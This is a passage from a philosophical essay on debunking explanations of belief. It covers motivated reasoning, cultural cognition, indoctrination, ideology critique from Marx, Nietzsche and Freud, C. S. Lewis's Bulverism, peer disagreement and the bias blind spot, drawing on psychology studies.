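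The main objection is that a concept can be useful even if no belief that uses it is true. Queloz largely accepts this. He distinguishes reasons for having a concept from reasons for applying it in a particular case, and illustrates the difference with the trial of Oscar Wilde. When a lawyer pressed Wilde to admit that a story was blasphemous, Wilde replied that "blasphemous" was not a word of his, rather than arguing that it did not fit the story. A genealogy like Craig's can show that we have good reason to use the word "know", but not that any particular person knows anything. Similarly, Williams explains why a community benefits if its members believe that truthfulness is good in itself, but the community would benefit in the same way if that belief were false.

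Usefulness is evidence of truth when a belief would probably not have been useful if it had been false. A tide table helps sailors only if it is roughly right, so a long record of safe arrivals is good evidence for it. But a team's belief that it will win may help it play better against any opponent, so this benefit is little or no evidence that the team will win.

The evidence may also support only part of a belief. In the 1850s, many London officials thought that the smell of sewage caused cholera. They built sewers to carry the smell away, and cholera declined because the sewers also kept sewage out of the drinking water. Their success was good evidence that removing sewage prevents cholera, but not that the smell was to blame, since the sewers would have worked just as well whether or not the smell was harmful. The same limit applies to the third-factor defense of moral realism, because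 the belief that babies ought to be kept warm would have been just as useful to parents if there were no moral truths.

Craig's genealogy gives some support to particular claims to knowledge. If the people in the trees had usually been wrong about tigers, picking them out as informants would not have been useful, and the villagers would soon have noticed. So the usefulness of the practice is evidence that its informants are mostly right about things like tigers. It is not evidence that they are right about what happens after death, because nobody in the village would have found out if they were wrong.

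## Convenience, emotion and social pressure

A team's belief that it will win can help the team whether or not it is true, and many political and moral beliefs similarly help the people who hold them. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes Connor, a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft, and Amy, a conservative judge. Amy thinks judges should ignore their own politics and follow the original meaning of a law, but the meaning she finds consistently supports the ruling she would have liked anyway. Both are sincere and can give sophisticated arguments. Worsnip calls such beliefs suspiciously convenient because they fit the believer's interests and desires so neatly.

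A belief's convenience is evidence of motivated reasoning, in which wanting to believe something helps produce the belief. Psychologists have found motivated reasoning in people with very different politics and levels of education. In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men. Motivated reasoning would lead Connor to exactly the belief he has, while unbiased reasoning would have led him to it only by coincidence.

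The coincidence is harder to accept when convenient beliefs form a pattern. If an unbiased reading of the law would favor Amy's politics in half of all cases, the chance of its doing so ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. (Her record would be less suspicious if old laws tended to have conservative meanings.)

White thought that when people's opinions follow their interests, this gives no reason for doubt beyond the disagreement itself. Worsnip answers that disagreement suggests at most that one side has reasoned badly when opinions are spread at random, but that both sides probably have when opinions follow interests.

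### How a wish selects the evidence

People usually cannot believe something just because they want to. According to Worsnip, the desire affects how they handle evidence. They look for arguments on the side they favor, give those arguments too much weight, and explain away evidence against it. They do not notice themselves doing this, so they think they have simply followed the evidence.

Someone who gives evidence too much weight ends up with a belief that the evidence does not support. It is less clear whether a selective search makes a belief irrational. Suppose a coffee drinker searches for the health benefits of coffee, reads five studies that found some, and stops. She may assess each study fairly, and together they may well support her belief that coffee is good for her. Worsnip reports that philosophers disagree about such cases. Thomas Kelly sees nothing irrational in her belief,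 because he thinks choosing what evidence to gather is a practical matter. Bernhard Salow argues that evidence no longer supports a belief for someone who knows that she has manipulated it.

A likelihood ratio helps explain why Salow seems to be right. If researchers have published hundreds of studies of coffee, someone looking for favorable studies could probably have found five whether or not coffee is good for her. Finding them is therefore little evidence that it is, even though learning this doesn't make the studies themselves any worse. A review that covered all the studies would be better evidence, because its results could have been unfavorable.

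Some philosophers think people in Connor's position should ask only whether their arguments are good. Eyal Tal argues that learning of a possible bias is never useful. If the belief is rational, the information is misleading, and if the belief is irrational, the person should already have given it up. Worsnip replies that people often fail to notice that a belief is irrational, and learning of a possible bias can help them notice. Going over the arguments again is not enough, because the wish that may have biased them will still be there. Connor therefore has a good reason to become less confident, though this reasoning does not determine by how much.

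### When an emotion is evidence

Emotions can distort reasoning, as wishes do, but they can also be evidence. Disgust at the smell of rotten meat is a response to substances that bacteria release as they break the meat down. People feel this disgust much more often when meat has gone bad than when it is fresh, so feeling it is a good reason to think the meat is unsafe, even for someone who has never heard of bacteria.

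In a 1986 study, the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues dipped a dead cockroach into a glass of juice. People no longer wanted to drink the juice, although they knew that the cockroach was sterile. They would have felt the same disgust whether or not the cockroach carried germs, so their disgust was not evidence that the juice was unsafe.

The fact that a belief came from an emotion is therefore no objection to it. We can learn little from Greene's evidence that an alarm-like response drives the judgment against pushing a man off a footbridge until we know what triggers that response. It also matters whether the person has evidence independent of the emotion. A nervous plane passenger may point to strange noises from the engine, but if only a frightened person would have found them strange, the noises add little evidence beyond the fear itself.

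### Loyalty to a group

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about disputed facts that match the outlook of one's group. McKenna, in *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief*, draws on a 2011 study of what Americans think scientists agree about. People on the left tended to say, correctly, that scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, while people on the right tended to say scientists are divided. But people on the left tended to deny that scientists agree on safe ways to bury nuclear waste, although the US National Academy of Sciences had reported that they do. Each side thought most scientists shared its view of concealed-carry gun laws, though the Academy had found the evidence on them inconclusive.

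McKenna concludes that cultural cognition is an unreliable guide to such questions, and that anyone who learns that it produced their belief should become less confident in it. This includes people who accept that humans are warming the planet, if they do so out of loyalty. They might reply that they can rely on experts instead, but McKenna answers that people's politics also affect whom they regard as an expert. In the same line of research, people thought less of a scientist's expertise when the scientist disagreed with them, even if his or her credentials were excellent.

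McKenna admits that a few topics are too small a sample to show how reliable cultural cognition is. A person whose belief began in loyalty can also find other reasons for it later. For example, someone who reads and accepts the Academy's reports on both warming and nuclear waste has a reason to believe in human-caused warming that does not depend on which side likes the conclusion.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their skill and care in using numbers, and then showed each of them a table of results from an invented study. For some people the study was about whether a skin cream cured rashes, and for others it was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. They also switched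 the column headings, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions for different people.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains how a table of policy data can mislead people. Suppose that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that bans increase crime. But crime rose in about 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the cities with a ban did better.

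The task was hard, and 59% of the answers were wrong. Among roughly the top tenth in numeracy, 75% read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly. Numeracy helped with the gun table mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were not. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people accept the obvious answer when they like it and do the harder calculation when they don't. (These figures come from a draft of the paper, which they published in 2017.)

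The finding about numeracy has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. These totals depend partly on the definition of success. Tintarev and colleagues tested 746 people in Western Europe and reported that they had reproduced the effect, but they found no greater polarization among the most numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues count this study as a failure.

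Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a larger test with 2,355 Americans, using the original numbers and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer did not suit them. On gun control, politics made a difference of about 19 points among the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate, the reverse of what we would expect from the original study. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people favored evidence that suited their attitudes, but its results did not settle whether numeracy affected this. So there is good evidence that people read political data in a biased way, but little evidence that numeracy increases this bias.

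The bias in the larger study was also modest. Suppose a woman reads such tables correctly 90% of the time when the answer suits her politics and 81% of the time when it does not, and that she has no other evidence about a given table. By Bayes's rule, she should be about 83% confident in a reading she likes and 89% confident in one she dislikes. The bias makes little difference for a single table, but it could mislead her badly if it affected everything she read for years.

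### Trusting one's own side

In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that people who follow their group are usually reasoning well. He compares people who reject climate science to a tourist who uses a map from the tourist office sensibly but gets lost because pranksters tampered with it. Similarly, Levy argues, people come to reject well-established science because others have polluted the information around them.

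Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, points out that nobody can check climate science alone, since even climate scientists depend on colleagues in other specialties. Everyone therefore has to decide whom to believe. It is reasonable to prefer people who seem competent and share one's values, because they are less likely to exploit one's trust. A political party's leaders seem to its supporters to meet both conditions. Distrust can also be reasonable. Levy notes that distrust of official health advice is highest in groups that have suffered medical neglect and unethical experiments.

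On this view, two people can respond rationally to the same report and reach opposite conclusions because they already trusted its source to different degrees. Levy thinks most experiments on political bias ignore this, though he grants the issue is still highly controversial. Stagnaro and colleagues took account of what people already believed about the topic, and politics still made a difference of about 8 points. This counts somewhat against Levy, though believing something about a topic is different from trusting a source.

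Some survey answers may not express beliefs. Levy describes a study in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people unlabeled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's first inaugurations and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, yet a substantial minority of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's. Levy thinks they were showing support for their side. If so, part of the apparent effect of loyalty on belief may be an effect on what people tell researchers.

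Even if Levy is right that followers are rational, learning about their sources can give them a reason to become less confident. The tourist did nothing wrong, but should stop using the map after hearing about the pranksters. People also have a general reason to be cautious about trusting those who share their values. Both sides do this and reach opposite conclusions about the same facts, so it cannot reliably lead both to the truth.

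### Indoctrination

Some teaching shapes whom people trust as well as what they believe. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, imagine Ernest, a minister in New York in the 1880s who preaches against votes for women. He once sympathized with the cause, but his seminary teachers rebuked him for it. When his aunt tells him that he opposes votes for women only because of his upbringing, she is suggesting that his teachers indoctrinated him, not just that he would have thought differently if he had grown up elsewhere.

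DiPaolo and Simpson describe five marks of indoctrination. Teachers discourage critical questions, treat belief as a matter of loyalty, and teach students to trust believers and distrust critics. They also encourage students to feel proud of believing and afraid or ashamed of doubting, and they repeat the doctrine far more often than students need in order to learn it. The more a school does these things, the more accurate it is to call its teaching indoctrination.

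Not all teaching by fear is indoctrination. A parent may frighten a toddler away from a hot stove because the toddler cannot yet understand the reasons, and this does not stop the child from understanding them later. Teaching a child that people who give up their belief in God will be damned is different, because it makes the child afraid to examine the belief.

White and Mogensen would say that Ernest should worry about the able people who disagree with him. DiPaolo and Simpson reply that he will think he has already taken them into account, because he learned at the seminary to think little of them. He needs to consider how he was taught, because indoctrination usually produces false beliefs. DiPaolo and Simpson point out in *The Origin of Belief* that even people who approve of indoctrinating children into their own creed must accept this. Catholics who approve of it, for example, think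 that children indoctrinated into Islam or atheism are learning falsehoods.

DiPaolo and Simpson call indoctrination anti-reliable because it produces more false beliefs than true ones, but this does not make it worse than chance. Suppose that ten communities of equal size each indoctrinate their children into a different creed, and that the creeds conflict and only one is true. Nine tenths of the children will have a false creed, as they would if they had drawn their creeds from a hat. A child who finds this out has no evidence that their own creed is false. DiPaolo and Simpson allow for this possibility, and say that merely unreliable teaching would still require people to become less confident, though usually by less than anti-reliable teaching would. The argument also applies only where the creeds conflict. If all ten teach that stealing is wrong, their disagreements about other things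 are no reason to doubt it.

### Checks before lowering confidence

Someone who suspects that one of these causes influenced a belief can often check, and it is best to start with when the belief began. This is more reliable than introspection, because biased reasoning feels like any other reasoning. If Connor already thought that income tax was theft when he was a penniless student, his fortune did not give him the belief, though it may have made him slower to question it. He can also list the inconvenient conclusions he has reached. The fewer he finds, the more reason he has to worry about bias.

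Another check is to imagine that a study had found the opposite, much as Kahan and colleagues reversed a result by switching the headings. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty research on whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but asking whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result removed most of the bias.

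Other people can help, especially if they want a different answer. Levy reports that about 10% of people solve the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle, when they work alone, but about 70% do when they work in groups. He adds that people are poor at finding faults in arguments for conclusions they accept, and much better when they reject the conclusion. The coffee drinker could therefore ask a friend who dislikes coffee to look for the studies she missed. Levy thinks such discussions go best between people who share enough values to respect each other's judgment.

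A belief that rests on trust can be tested by checking its source. A party supporter can look up whether what the party's experts predicted came true, or whether those experts ever report findings that hurt their own side. For a belief learned in childhood, DiPaolo and Simpson suggest asking relatives and former teachers how the school treated doubts, and comparing the answers with other people's schooling. Sometimes people have to leave a community before they can see what was wrong with its teaching. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom DiPaolo and Simpson quote, grew up in a racist community and realized only after leaving at eighteen that what his parents, pastor and teachers had taught him about race was false.

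## Ideology and the interests a belief serves

Critics of ideology use the word to mean a set of shared beliefs and values that people hold because it serves somebody's power, class interest or psychological needs. The belief that income tax is theft suits Connor, but these critics are more interested in why the people who clean Connor's house might believe it too. The philosopher Paul Ricoeur called the best-known critics of this kind, Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud, the "school of suspicion", because they taught people to distrust their own accounts of why they think as they do.

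### The school of suspicion

Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in the 1840s that the prevailing ideas of any period are those of its ruling class. The class that controls the production of goods also controls the production of ideas, so people who own no printing presses mostly read what the owners choose to print. In their account, some members of the ruling class specialize in thinking and make their living by refining the class's illusions about itself. The other members are busy running things and mostly accept these ideas.

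Marx and Engels thought that a class that wants power has to present its own interest as everyone's. They did not think that rulers are usually lying, and they allowed that at first the claim is partly true. When the French middle class overthrew the aristocracy, many workers were able to rise, though only by joining the middle class. The illusion is to treat ideas that suit one period as valid for all time. For example, they thought the separation of powers became the leading political doctrine where king, aristocracy and middle class were competing for control, and that people then mistook it for an eternal law. If they were right, the explanation counts only against the claim that the doctrine is eternal, and separating powers may still be a good way to run a government.

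In *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche asks under what conditions people invented the judgments "good" and "evil", and what those judgments are worth. He rejects the theory that people first praised unselfish acts because they were useful and later forgot the reason. He argues that people could hardly have forgotten, since such acts are still useful every day. In his account, aristocrats first used "good" to describe themselves, and "bad" just meant common or low. The people beneath them resented this but were too weak to fight, so they took an "imaginary revenge" by reversing the values. The poor and the suffering became good, and the powerful became evil. Nietzsche attributes this "slave revolt" to the priests of ancient Judaism and thinks Christianity inherited its results.

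Nietzsche's evidence is thin. Much of it consists of word origins, some of them guesses, such as his suggestion that the German *gut* ("good") is the same word as the name of the Goths. Besides, a value that began in resentment might still be a good one. Nietzsche says his theories of origin were only one of many means to his real purpose, which was to question the value of morality. He wanted to know whether it has helped or hindered human beings, and he feared that a morality of pity was making them safer but pettier.

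Freud claimed in 1927 that religious doctrines are illusions, meaning that wishes are prominent among their causes. A small child is helpless and looks to its father for protection. Adults discover that they are still helpless, so they cling to a more powerful father. Belief in a kindly providence calms their fear of life's dangers, belief in a moral order satisfies their wish for justice, and a future life would give these wishes time to come true.

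Freud calls a belief an illusion when a wish lies behind it, whether or not the belief is true. Aristotle's belief that vermin grow out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because no wish lay behind it. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was both, because it was false and he badly wanted to find one. A poor girl who expects a prince to come and fetch her also has an illusion, but hers could turn out to be true. Freud accordingly says that we can neither prove nor refute most religious doctrines.

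Freud still thinks the origin of religious doctrines should affect our attitude to them. He finds it odd that a God and an afterlife are exactly what we would wish for, and says it would be odder still if our ignorant ancestors had solved such difficult riddles. The same sort of coincidence counted against Connor. But the argument's force depends on how well the doctrines fit people's wishes, and many believers have lived in terror of hell. Freud also argues that the evidence for the doctrines is poor, because they come from people who believed much else that we now reject, and from texts that contradict themselves. He admits that this argument does not depend on psychoanalysis.

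### Three ways to criticize a belief system

Critics of ideology often make several complaints at once, which the philosopher Raymond Geuss separated in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). We can criticize a belief system for its epistemic faults, for example because its beliefs are false or unsupported, or because it treats something people made as a fact of nature. We can criticize its function if it helps keep an unjust arrangement going, and its origin, especially if people hold it because of motives they could not admit to themselves.

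Suppose that the people of a mill town wrongly believe that any worker who tries hard can become a manager. The owner almost always promotes his relatives, but the workers have heard about two exceptions and honestly generalized from them. The mill pays and treats them well, and the belief does no harm, so it can be criticized only on epistemic grounds.

In another version, the belief is true, and the workers learned it from accurate promotion records. The belief also leads them to think that anyone still poor must be lazy, so they put up with a mill that pays injured workers nothing. A critic can object to the belief's effects on the town, but not to the evidence for it or to how the workers acquired it.

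Now suppose that the records support the owner's belief that hard work leads to promotion, and that the belief harms nobody because the law protects injured workers. The owner has never looked at the records. He holds the belief because it lets him enjoy his money without guilt, and he would be ashamed to discover this. The criticism of origin succeeds against the way he holds the belief, which he could correct by reading the records, but it does not count against what he believes.

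People who succeed with one of these criticisms often think they have established the others. Someone who sees that a belief helps sustain an unjust arrangement is likely to conclude that it is false, but the workers' belief in the second version of the story was true.

### From causes to justification

In *The Hermeneutics of Suspicion*, Leiter (2005) complains that recent interpreters have dropped the causal claims of Marx and Freud and turned both men into moral philosophers. He thinks that Marx, Nietzsche and Freud were all naturalists, who saw philosophy as continuous with the scientific study of causes. In his view, explaining conscious life by its real causes helps to criticize what people consciously think. One of his examples is the opinion that an inheritance tax is an immoral "death tax". The suspicious explanation is that people hold this opinion because it serves the interests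 of the ruling classes.

Leiter connects causes with justification through a problem that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, when he showed that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In an example adapted from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a hiker mistakes a shaggy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. She happens to be right, because there is a sheep behind a hedge. Many philosophers say that she does not know there is a sheep because her belief has the wrong kind of cause. If class interest produced the opinion about inheritance tax, that opinion seems to have the wrong kind of cause too.

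White objects that even if a belief's cause prevents it from being knowledge, the believer may still be justified in holding it. The hiker's belief, for example, is reasonable, and Gettier's problem arises only because such beliefs are reasonable.

Leiter can answer by appealing directly to unreliability. Just as the hiker loses her justification when somebody tells her about the dog, a voter may lose hers on learning that her opinion came from a process that would have produced it whether or not the tax was just. A reliabilist would add that such a process never justified the opinion. But this answer requires showing more than that somebody's interests were involved. Perhaps wealthy newspaper owners are the reason the voter heard that inheritance tax falls on money the dead person had already paid tax on. If that is a good argument, the owners' motives matter no more than the clerk who drew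 the juror's name.

Dole, in *Reframing the Masters of Suspicion*, describes the theories of Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as suspicious explanations, which account for large-scale social phenomena by hidden factors and carry a "negative ethical charge". According to a review in Reading Religion, Dole corrects Ricoeur by arguing that the three were explaining causes rather than replacing one interpretation with another. If so, we can ask for evidence of the causes. We should be careful with such explanations, because hidden factors are hard to check and explanations that make our opponents look bad are pleasant to accept.

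### When "it serves the powerful" explains a belief

A functional explanation accounts for something by its effects. For example, birds have light skeletons because light skeletons help them fly. Earlier birds with lighter skeletons flew better and left more offspring, which is why later birds have light skeletons. The explanation therefore does not require an effect to come before its cause.

A critic of ideology may say that people hold a belief because it helps the powerful. For this to be right, the belief must help the powerful, and that help must be part of the reason people hold it. Critics often show only that the belief helps. The belief that the earth is round helps people who sell globes, but that isn't why people hold it.

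G. A. Cohen, who worried about how his Oxford education had shaped his beliefs, was also the leading defender of Marx's functional explanations. In a 1978 book he argued that we can have evidence for such an explanation before we know how it works. He said that even before Darwin discovered the mechanism, people had good reason to think that animals have useful organs because those organs are useful. For ideology, the evidence might be that a belief regularly appears in societies where it would strengthen the rulers. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that without a mechanism we cannot rule out coincidence, or some third factor that produces both the belief and the benefit. Elster's caution seems right here, because no process like natural selection ensures that rulers get the beliefs they need. Charles I of England would have benefited from a widespread belief in the divine right of kings,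 but too few of his subjects held it to prevent his execution.

A belief that serves the powerful may spread in several ways, which leave different evidence. The powerful may spread it on purpose. A 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the words "Doubt is our product", which are clear evidence of intention. The belief may also spread without a plan, for instance if newspapers that offend advertisers go out of business and the others survive. In that case we should find that newspapers closed, or changed their opinions, after they lost advertising. Or people may find it less painful to think that their hardships are fair than that they are unfair and permanent. A belief that spread for this reason could be popular among the poor even where nobody rich had promoted it.

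The defense of slavery in the American South is a well-documented case. In the late eighteenth century, many leading Southerners called slavery a necessary evil. By the 1830s, cotton had made it much more profitable, abolitionists were attacking it, and politicians such as John C. Calhoun were calling it a positive good. So the doctrine became popular as slaveholders came to have more at stake. Some of its supporters also stopped their neighbors from reading the other side. In 1835 a mob in Charleston broke into the post office, took antislavery pamphlets and burned them.

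The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with similar towns that did not have it. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. This supports the idea that those who control the media can influence what other people think, though the effect of this one channel was small and votes are only an indirect sign of beliefs.

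Even a successful functional explanation does not debunk a belief that is useful only if it is roughly right, as the sailors' tide table is. Calhoun's doctrine served slaveholders well despite being false, so its usefulness did not depend on its truth.

### What a concept does

Srinivasan doubts that critical genealogies are mainly useful for showing that beliefs are unjustified. She thinks they can also help us see what effects our concepts and ways of describing people have, and ask whether we should keep them. She uses "worldmaking" to mean changing the world by changing how we represent it.

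A belief can be justified even if the concept it uses serves someone's interests. People who called a child illegitimate were often right that the parents were unmarried, and had good evidence for it. But the concept of illegitimacy helped to keep property within marriage, and under English common law an illegitimate child could not inherit from either parent. Learning this history may give people a reason to stop classifying children this way, as Parliament largely did in 1987, but it gives them no reason to doubt that the parents were unmarried.

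Nietzsche asked this sort of question about morality as a whole, and Craig gives a favorable answer to the same sort of question about knowledge. White's objection to Leiter does not apply here, because the critic makes no claim about justification. But the critic needs evidence of what the concept does now, which may differ from what it did when it arose, and must also judge whether its effects are bad. Someone who thinks property ought to stay within marriage could read the history of illegitimacy as a defense of the concept.

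### Mannheim's problem

The critic's own judgments have causes too, and the sociologist Karl Mannheim made this the central problem of *Ideology and Utopia* (1929). People had long accused their opponents of disguising their interests. Marxists went further and traced an opponent's whole outlook to social class. Mannheim thought consistent critics must examine their own outlook the same way. But if everybody thinks from some social position, it is hard to see what entitles one person to call another's view ideological.

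After calling religion an illusion, Freud wondered whether political principles might be illusions too, and whether the conviction that observation and reasoning tell us about reality had any better basis. He said he lacked the means for so large an inquiry.

Mannheim answered that a view can depend on a social position and still have value. People who look at a landscape from different places see different parts of it, and by comparing what they see we can learn more than any one of them knows. He hoped that intellectuals could compare political outlooks in this way, because they come from various classes and their education exposes them to conflicting opinions. Marx and Engels would not have shared this hope, since they thought that many intellectuals made their living from the ruling class's illusions. Combining outlooks also doesn't help when one of them is wrong, so a compromise between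 Calhoun's view of slavery and that of the people he enslaved would not help anyone understand it better.

Some Marxists and feminists reply that people in certain social positions are better placed to see certain things. A servant has to learn a lot about her employers' habits and moods, while they can remain ignorant of hers. She therefore understands life in the house better than they do, but not necessarily why some people become servants. A person's class also doesn't determine what they can understand. Marx was a lawyer's son, and Engels came from a family of cotton manufacturers.

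Karl Popper argued in 1945 that objectivity does not require impartial people. Scientists can be as biased as anyone, but they publish their work, and rivals with different biases try to find mistakes in it. This is a good answer for causal claims about ideology, because a loyal Fox News viewer can check DellaVigna and Kaplan's data for mistakes. It is less helpful when the critic says that an arrangement is unjust, because people on different sides may not agree about what would count as a mistake.

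Critics can also admit that they have a social position and deny that this alone discredits anyone. Everybody has one, so having one is not evidence that a particular person is wrong. Critics who have further evidence that interests distorted an opponent's belief should look for the same kind of evidence about themselves. A professor at a public university who says that rich people oppose taxes because of their wealth should consider whether a salary paid out of taxes has made the case for taxes look better than it is.

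## Explaining an opponent's belief instead of answering it

If a professor on a public salary says that a rich man opposes taxes because he is rich, the rich man can reply that the professor supports them because they pay his salary. Both may be right about each other, but neither has addressed whether the taxes are a good idea. C. S. Lewis, in *God in the Dock*, calls this way of arguing Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy realizes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument", since he can assume that an opponent is wrong and simply explain the error.

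Bulver's father was right that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, because the third side is the straight path between two corners and the other two are a detour. Being a man may have contributed to his saying so, if he learned geometry at a school that did not admit girls, but that has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

Lewis's rule is that one has to show that people are wrong before explaining what led them to the error. He imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Anyone who wonders whether this is wishful thinking should check his figures. His psychology matters only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case a wish may help to explain the mistake.

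Lewis wrote the essay in the 1940s with the followers of Freud and Marx in mind. He thought both sides of any dispute could use their tactic. A critic of Christianity might say that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. Lewis can answer that modern people have every reason to hope that nobody will punish them for ignoring Christian morality. People would have these motives whether Christianity was true or false, so they do not help anyone decide which it is.

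Lewis held that a belief is worthless if we can account for it entirely by causes that are not reasons, and he complained that Bulverists find such beliefs only in their opponents. But a person can have both a motive for a belief and good reasons for it, so finding a motive does not show that the belief is due entirely to causes that are not reasons.

### Taking someone's word

Lewis says that nobody could reach any conclusion about his bank balance by examining his psychological condition. That is too strong when the person judging cannot see the accounts. Suppose a friend asks for a loan and says he has plenty of money in the bank. If he has often said this when he was overdrawn, his optimism is a good reason not to rely on his word now, though it does not show that his account is empty.

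An argument gives reasons that the listener can examine, and those reasons are equally good whoever offers them. Someone who offers only his word asks the listener to treat his saying something as evidence that it is true. His saying it is evidence only if he would be less likely to say it if it were false. His motives can affect that likelihood, so they matter when judging his testimony in a way that they don't when judging a proof about triangles.

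Many arguments also require some trust. A chemist who works for a drug company may publish an analysis showing that a drug is safe. Readers can check the statistics, and the chemist's salary is not a reason to reject them. But readers may have to take the company's word that it published all its trials, and its interest in selling the drug is a good reason to ask for more evidence that it did. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, mentions a similar problem in court. A lawyer looks for experts who support the client's case, so a juror may give their agreement less weight even if they are all honest and unbiased.

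### Disagreement between equals

An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as reliable on a question as oneself. Suppose two bookkeepers equally good at arithmetic add up the same column and get different totals. Each should surely become less confident until they have checked. According to the conciliatory view, the same is true when peers disagree about politics or philosophy. On Christensen's version, a person should become substantially less confident when a peer disagrees, unless she has an independent reason to discount the peer's opinion.

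On the steadfast view, a person who learns that a peer disagrees with her may sometimes remain as confident as before. One argument for this is like Dworkin's answer to Cohen's worry. If she assessed the evidence correctly and her peer did not, her conclusion still has good support and his does not. A conciliatory philosopher will reply that the peer could say the same, and that the person cannot tell who made the mistake just from how good her own reasoning seems to her. But able philosophers reject the conciliatory view, so its supporters seem bound to become less confident in it.

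Ballantyne observes that both camps allow a person to resist the pressure to change her mind by showing that her opponent is biased. If she succeeds, he is no longer her peer on that question, and his opinion gives her less reason to doubt her own.

Ballantyne's example is a dispute between two Harvard philosophers, Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick. Nozick had argued that the state has no right to tax some people to help others. Putnam disagreed, and reported in a book from the early 1980s that they had discussed politics at length, patiently and with open minds, without settling anything. He concluded that a "complex of emotions and judgments" kept Nozick from perceiving something important about politics, and added that Nozick thought much the same about him. Ballantyne thinks Putnam's diagnosis of Nozick was at least part of the reason Putnam did not change his mind.

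### What a charge of bias has to establish

Someone who is biased about a question tends to misjudge it, but may still be right in a given case. Ballantyne therefore holds that a charge of bias requires evidence about how the person forms opinions, and he considers several ways to get it.

Evidence that bias explains a peer's opinion is a reason to give that opinion less weight only if the evidence is independent of the disputed answer. Without this requirement, a person might reason that she is right, so her opponent is wrong, and that since he is intelligent, has the same evidence and has had time to correct any slip, bias must have misled him. Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would allow anyone to dismiss anyone, including people who know far more than they do. Lewis's rule that one must show that an opponent is wrong before explaining why does not rule it out, because each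 side in a dispute between equals thinks it has already done so and can feel entitled to move on to the explanation.

Sometimes a person's failure to accept overwhelming evidence is enough to show bias. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen notes that some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever, sincere and familiar with the photographs taken from space. We can reasonably suspect that something is interfering with their judgment. But disputes between peers rarely involve such powerful evidence, and van Inwagen doubts that philosophy contains any conclusive arguments for substantive claims.

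One can also discount an opponent's belief by pointing to a known cause of bias. In an example of Christensen's, you attend a high-school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that Kirsten played better, because you already knew that parents tend to favor their own children. Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favoritism. A charge of bias therefore requires that you know of nothing that would correct the bias, and that you have looked, since otherwise you could meet the first requirement by remaining ignorant.

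The philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this makes him more neutral about philosophy and politics. He therefore thinks he can sometimes attribute well-known intellectuals' disagreement with him to their bias. He admits that he risks "sounding like a bit of a jerk". The inference is reasonable if he really is less biased than they are and can rule out other explanations, such as a small difference in evidence. But it is unclear how he could know that he is less biased.

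### Seeing bias in other people

Psychologists have found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. One cause is that people judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by looking inward, which seldom reveals bias. Looking inward can also mislead them, because they remember how hard they tried to be fair.

More information about other people's thoughts does not solve the problem. In experiments that Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler published in 2007, observers read or heard detailed reports of what other people had been thinking. The observers believed the reports but still considered themselves less biased than those people.

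Disagreement also leads people to suspect bias. In a 2005 study, American and Canadian students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq were more likely than its supporters to think self-interest had biased him. The study does not show whether he was biased. If the invasion was a mistake, bias might explain the mistake, so opponents had some reason to suspect bias. But if they suspected it only because they opposed the invasion, they could not use that suspicion as a further reason to oppose the invasion.

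People like to think well of themselves. In a 1977 survey, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average. People can also be too cynical about others. Ballantyne cites a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich in which people sometimes expected others to be more biased than they turned out to be.

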